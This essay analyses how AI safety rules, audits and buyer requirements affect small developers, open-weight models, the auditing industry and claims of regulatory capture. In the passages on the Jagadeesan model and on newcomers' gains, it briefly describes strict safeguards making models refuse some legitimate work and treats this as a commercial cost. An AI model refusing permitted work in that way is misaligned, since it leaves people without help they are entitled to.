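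Privacy law had a similar effect on smaller firms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies that found technology companies' profits fell by 2.1 percent and production costs rose by 0.1 to 0.6 percent under the European Union's data-protection regulation. These averages are modest, but the burden fell on small firms, and large ones benefited from the resulting concentration.

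### Who is exempt

Lawmakers can protect small developers by exempting them from the heaviest duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two main state laws on frontier AI, both reserve those duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that only five to eight companies exceed that threshold in California.

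A $20 million programme would cost a developer just above that revenue threshold 4 percent of its revenue. It might prefer to sell itself to a larger company that already runs a programme. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, which doesn't prioritise selling products, could train a very capable model while earning almost nothing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes alternatives, including thresholds based on the computing power used in training or on a model's effect on society. A computing threshold would cover a rich laboratory with no customers, but it could also cover a start-up that had spent most of its capital on one training run.

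Customers have less reason than lawmakers to make exceptions for new developers. A bank that needs an audited model needs it from every supplier, and may be stricter with one it doesn't know. A buyer's requirement could therefore be harder on new developers than a law with the same content.

Large developers that already run thorough tests would gain on those that don't, because they could satisfy buyers at little extra cost while their rivals would have to hire staff and postpone releases. They would not necessarily earn more than they do today, however. If every release took a month longer, all large developers would collect some of their income later.

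### When scrutiny helps a newcomer

Safety requirements can also make it easier to enter the market, if they fall mainly on the companies already there. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows this with a mathematical model of an established company and a newcomer. Each company labels some of its training examples with the most useful answer and the rest with the safest one, then trains a single model on all of them. More safety examples make the model safer but less useful. A company damages its reputation if its model is too unsafe, and the established company faces a stricter limit because regulators and the public watch it more closely. Customers choose whichever model is more useful.

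In the simplest case, the newcomer has no safety limit and the established company has unlimited data. The newcomer can still catch up with a finite amount of data, which is roughly

N = K / s^(2/ν)

Here, s is the share of its examples that the established company labels for safety, and ν measures how quickly errors shrink as data grows. The constant K is larger when the safe and useful answers tend to agree. With ν at 0.34, an estimate from real language models, raising s from 10 to 20 percent would cut the data the newcomer needs by a factor of about 59. The factor is so large because errors shrink slowly as data grows, so a newcomer that has to match a slightly worse rival needs far less data.

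The newcomer's advantage is smaller when the established company's data is also limited. If the established company has little data, the newcomer needs about the same amount. In a middle range, each tenfold increase in the established company's data raises the amount the newcomer needs only 5.6-fold. Beyond that range, extra data hardly helps the established company, and the amount the newcomer needs stops growing.

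This result depends on the newcomer having a looser limit. Jagadeesan and colleagues measure the difference in limits by D, the gap in usefulness that would remain between the two companies if both had unlimited data. Halving D multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about 8, and this factor rises to about 15 at smaller values of D. If both companies have the same limit, D is zero, and no finite amount of data is enough for the newcomer to match a rival with unlimited data.

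The newcomer enters the market by being less safe, and Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that this leads to a race to the bottom. The result also requires safety to make a model less useful. Tsoy assumes in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* that extra safety training never makes a model less useful, in which case a looser safety limit would not help the newcomer. Real models probably fall between the two assumptions. A model that refuses dangerous requests sometimes refuses legitimate ones too, but a coding assistant that stops deleting files by mistake is both safer and more useful.

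Whether safety requirements help or hurt a newcomer depends on how much it must spend to comply and how much less strict its safeguards can be than an established developer's. Suppose strict safeguards make the established developer's model refuse some legitimate work, and a newcomer earns $10 million a year from the frustrated customers. If the newcomer is exempt, it keeps the $10 million. If it must run a lighter programme costing $5 million, it still gains $5 million. But if everyone must meet the same standard, the newcomer's model refuses the same work, so it loses the $10 million and pays $20 million for the full programme. The state laws resemble the exemption, and a bank's purchasing rules resemble the common standard.

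### Cheap models that anyone can download

Makers of open-weight models would have difficulty meeting a demand for audits. An audit covers the model as released, but any user can retrain the model, and the audit doesn't apply to the retrained version. Amodei argues that the maker also can't revoke access or update the safeguards once the weights are public, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). A maker that gives its model away also collects no user fees that could help pay for an audit.

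One advantage of open-weight models is that anyone can test them for as long as they like, whereas evaluators of closed models depend on the developer for access. A hospital could commission its own test of the exact version it plans to run, and then keep that version unchanged. It could also run the model on its own machines, which would resolve the worries about data custody that led customers to resist Anthropic's storage rule. But the hospital would have to pay for all this itself unless several buyers shared the cost.

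The main attraction of Amazon's new model, Ergo, is its price. "Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights" (The Rundown AI, December 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent at ten times the cost. Suppose Opus costs $1 a task and Ergo 10 cents. Ergo saves 90 cents per task but fails on 20 more tasks in every hundred, so it is the better buy only if a failure costs less than $4.50. A company that can check the output automatically may keep the cost of a failure below that, but if an engineer has to spend half an hour on each one, Opus is cheaper.

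The test measures ability, but the same calculation applies to accidents. Cheap models with little testing will appeal most where mistakes are easy to catch, and buyers will not count harm to anyone else.

Amazon presents Ergo as an American alternative to the Chinese models that dominate this part of the market. One of those models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests. Axios reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, but that detailed safety standards for American models did not yet exist in July. If such standards excluded Chinese models, Amazon and closed developers could gain some of the Chinese developers' customers, but researchers would lose models they can study and modify freely.

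In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign. Google and OpenAI signed, although Constantin's *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (2026) notes that both sell closed models, as Anthropic does. Nvidia has an interest in open-weight models because every company that runs a downloaded model needs chips.

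### The business of checking

Auditors and evaluators gain most directly, since developers pay for an audit whether or not it leads to a sale. The industry was still very small in 2025, when a California Assembly committee postponed a frontier AI bill's audit requirement until 2030 to give a "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. By contrast, the six companies in the White House accord had less than a month after the deadline was announced to hire auditors.

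Deloitte expanded its services for checking companies' AI controls in August (Umesh, 2026, *Deloitte rolls out new AI controls and assurance offering for enterprise use*). In October, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and AIUC launched the joint certification that Desai described. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

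Investors had already put money into specialists. Fortune reported in July 2025 that AIUC had raised $15 million, and TechCrunch reported that September that Irregular, which tests frontier models for security risks, had raised $80 million. Anthropic earned about $80 million every 15 hours in the second quarter of 2026. A 2024 study for the British government estimated that 524 firms in Britain sold AI assurance and employed about 12,500 people, but only 84 specialised in it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the government's later plan for the industry, explores ways to raise its quality.

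This is reasonable evidence that the industry is growing, but weaker evidence that buyers are paying for safer models. Funding reflects investors' expectations, and an accounting firm launches a new service in the hope of selling it. The accord's six contracts will be real purchases, but they are partly the result of political pressure. Revenue from testing frontier models would be the most useful figure, but the testing firms rarely publish it.

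Most of the money is likely to come from deployers. If each of the six signatories spent $20 million a year, the total would be $120 million. California estimates the first-year cost of its new privacy rules at $207 million for risk assessments and $835 million for automated decisions. Much of that is businesses' own staff time, but many small businesses would have to hire help. Rinehart calculates that a risk assessment officially estimated at $6,768 would cost $17,760 at a consultant's hourly rate.

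Sellers of compliance software would gain from this, because they can sell the same product to thousands of businesses. Vanta, which automates collecting evidence for security certificates, raised $150 million in July 2025 at a valuation of $4.15 billion, far more than any of the specialist testers. An industry that follows this demand will get better at documenting how a shop uses its chatbot. Only a few customers need tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, so the industry will have less reason to develop them.

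Cloud providers also gain with little risk. They can spread the cost of controls and certificates over every model they host, and they earn money whichever model the customer picks. Anthropic's new safeguards have customers store their own logs in the cloud, which brings the providers extra storage fees. Amazon and Google have more at stake because they also develop models.

Insurers gain if audits help them distinguish good risks from bad ones. They will probably sell more to deployers than to the largest developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that major AI developers are too poor to pay for the harm they might cause, and a company that can pay most claims itself needs insurance less. Insurers that rely on audits would also be exposed if every auditor missed the same fault in a popular model.

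Deployers in regulated industries have the most mixed prospects. A large bank already employs people who review suppliers, and a credible audit would save them work and perhaps let the bank use AI where it can't now. A small lender would have fewer people to read the same audit report. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that if the law puts testing duties on deployers, high costs could keep some out of the market or force them to leave. They may also lack enough access to the underlying model to fix the problems they find.

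### Do leading developers want to keep rivals out?

Safety rules can favour large firms, and critics suspect that large firms support them for that reason. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic had been the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly.

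*Anthropic Armageddon*, a September 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process too expensive for generic drugmakers. The comparison fits open-weight models quite well because, like generics, they offer much of the benefit at a fraction of the price.

Anthropic replies that the rules it supports spare small firms. Its co-founder Jack Clark said in The Decoder's *Trump’s AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture* that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone. Amodei went further in August 2026, saying that Anthropic tries to slow down frontier companies while "advantaging" smaller competitors (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Sacks objected that a regulator would leave models queuing for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage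 to China.

Kahn thinks safety rules are worth having even if they give big firms some advantage. Restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than a family restaurant does, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison illustrates the principle, but it is less helpful for AI because there are so few frontier developers. Diners would still have plenty of choice after a few hundred closures, whereas losing two frontier developers would change the whole market.

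The thresholds work well for small start-ups, but less well for a company like Mistral, which might grow past them, or for makers of open-weight models near the frontier. Companies can also capture regulators by opposing rules. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found that the arguments companies and governments most often used to justify capture were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape and that the national interest is at stake.

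Besides the wish to exclude competitors, economists offer a second selfish reason for a developer to support regulation. A rule that also binds rivals eases the pressure to race, as Bueno de Mesquita points out in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. This second motive would benefit the public much more than the first, and the two should lead a developer to behave differently.

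| What to observe | If the aim is to keep rivals out | If the aim is to ease the race |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the developer wants the rule to cover | Cheap competitors, even those far behind | Itself and its closest rivals |
| What kind of rule it prefers | Licences and paperwork that cost each firm the same | Limits on speed, which cost the leader most |
| Public money for testing small firms' models | Opposes it | Has little reason to oppose it |
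| What it does once the rule applies | Keeps its pace and raises prices | Slows down and spends more on safety |
| Share prices when the rule passes | The leader's rise and its rivals' fall | Those of all the racing firms rise |

Anthropic's record so far fits somewhat better with the aim of easing the race. It has supported revenue thresholds, and Amodei's proposal that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research would hurt the developer with the best model most. Axios reports that Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state sue companies that failed to comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. The tougher bill would burden Anthropic too, but a company with Anthropic's revenue can most easily afford fixed costs like these tests.

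The last two observations cannot be made until there is a binding rule, and Anthropic's shares have traded only since November. Even then, the motives might be hard to separate. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can make a race safer in some circumstances, so a rule that drove out a competitor could both improve safety and benefit the remaining firms.

Open-weight models offer the clearest test of a developer's motives for supporting safety rules. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for these models while addressing their particular risks. Many are too weak to cause a catastrophe but good enough to replace Claude for ordinary office work at a much lower price. A developer trying to protect its sales would have reason to want heavy testing requirements for those models, while one worried about the race would not.
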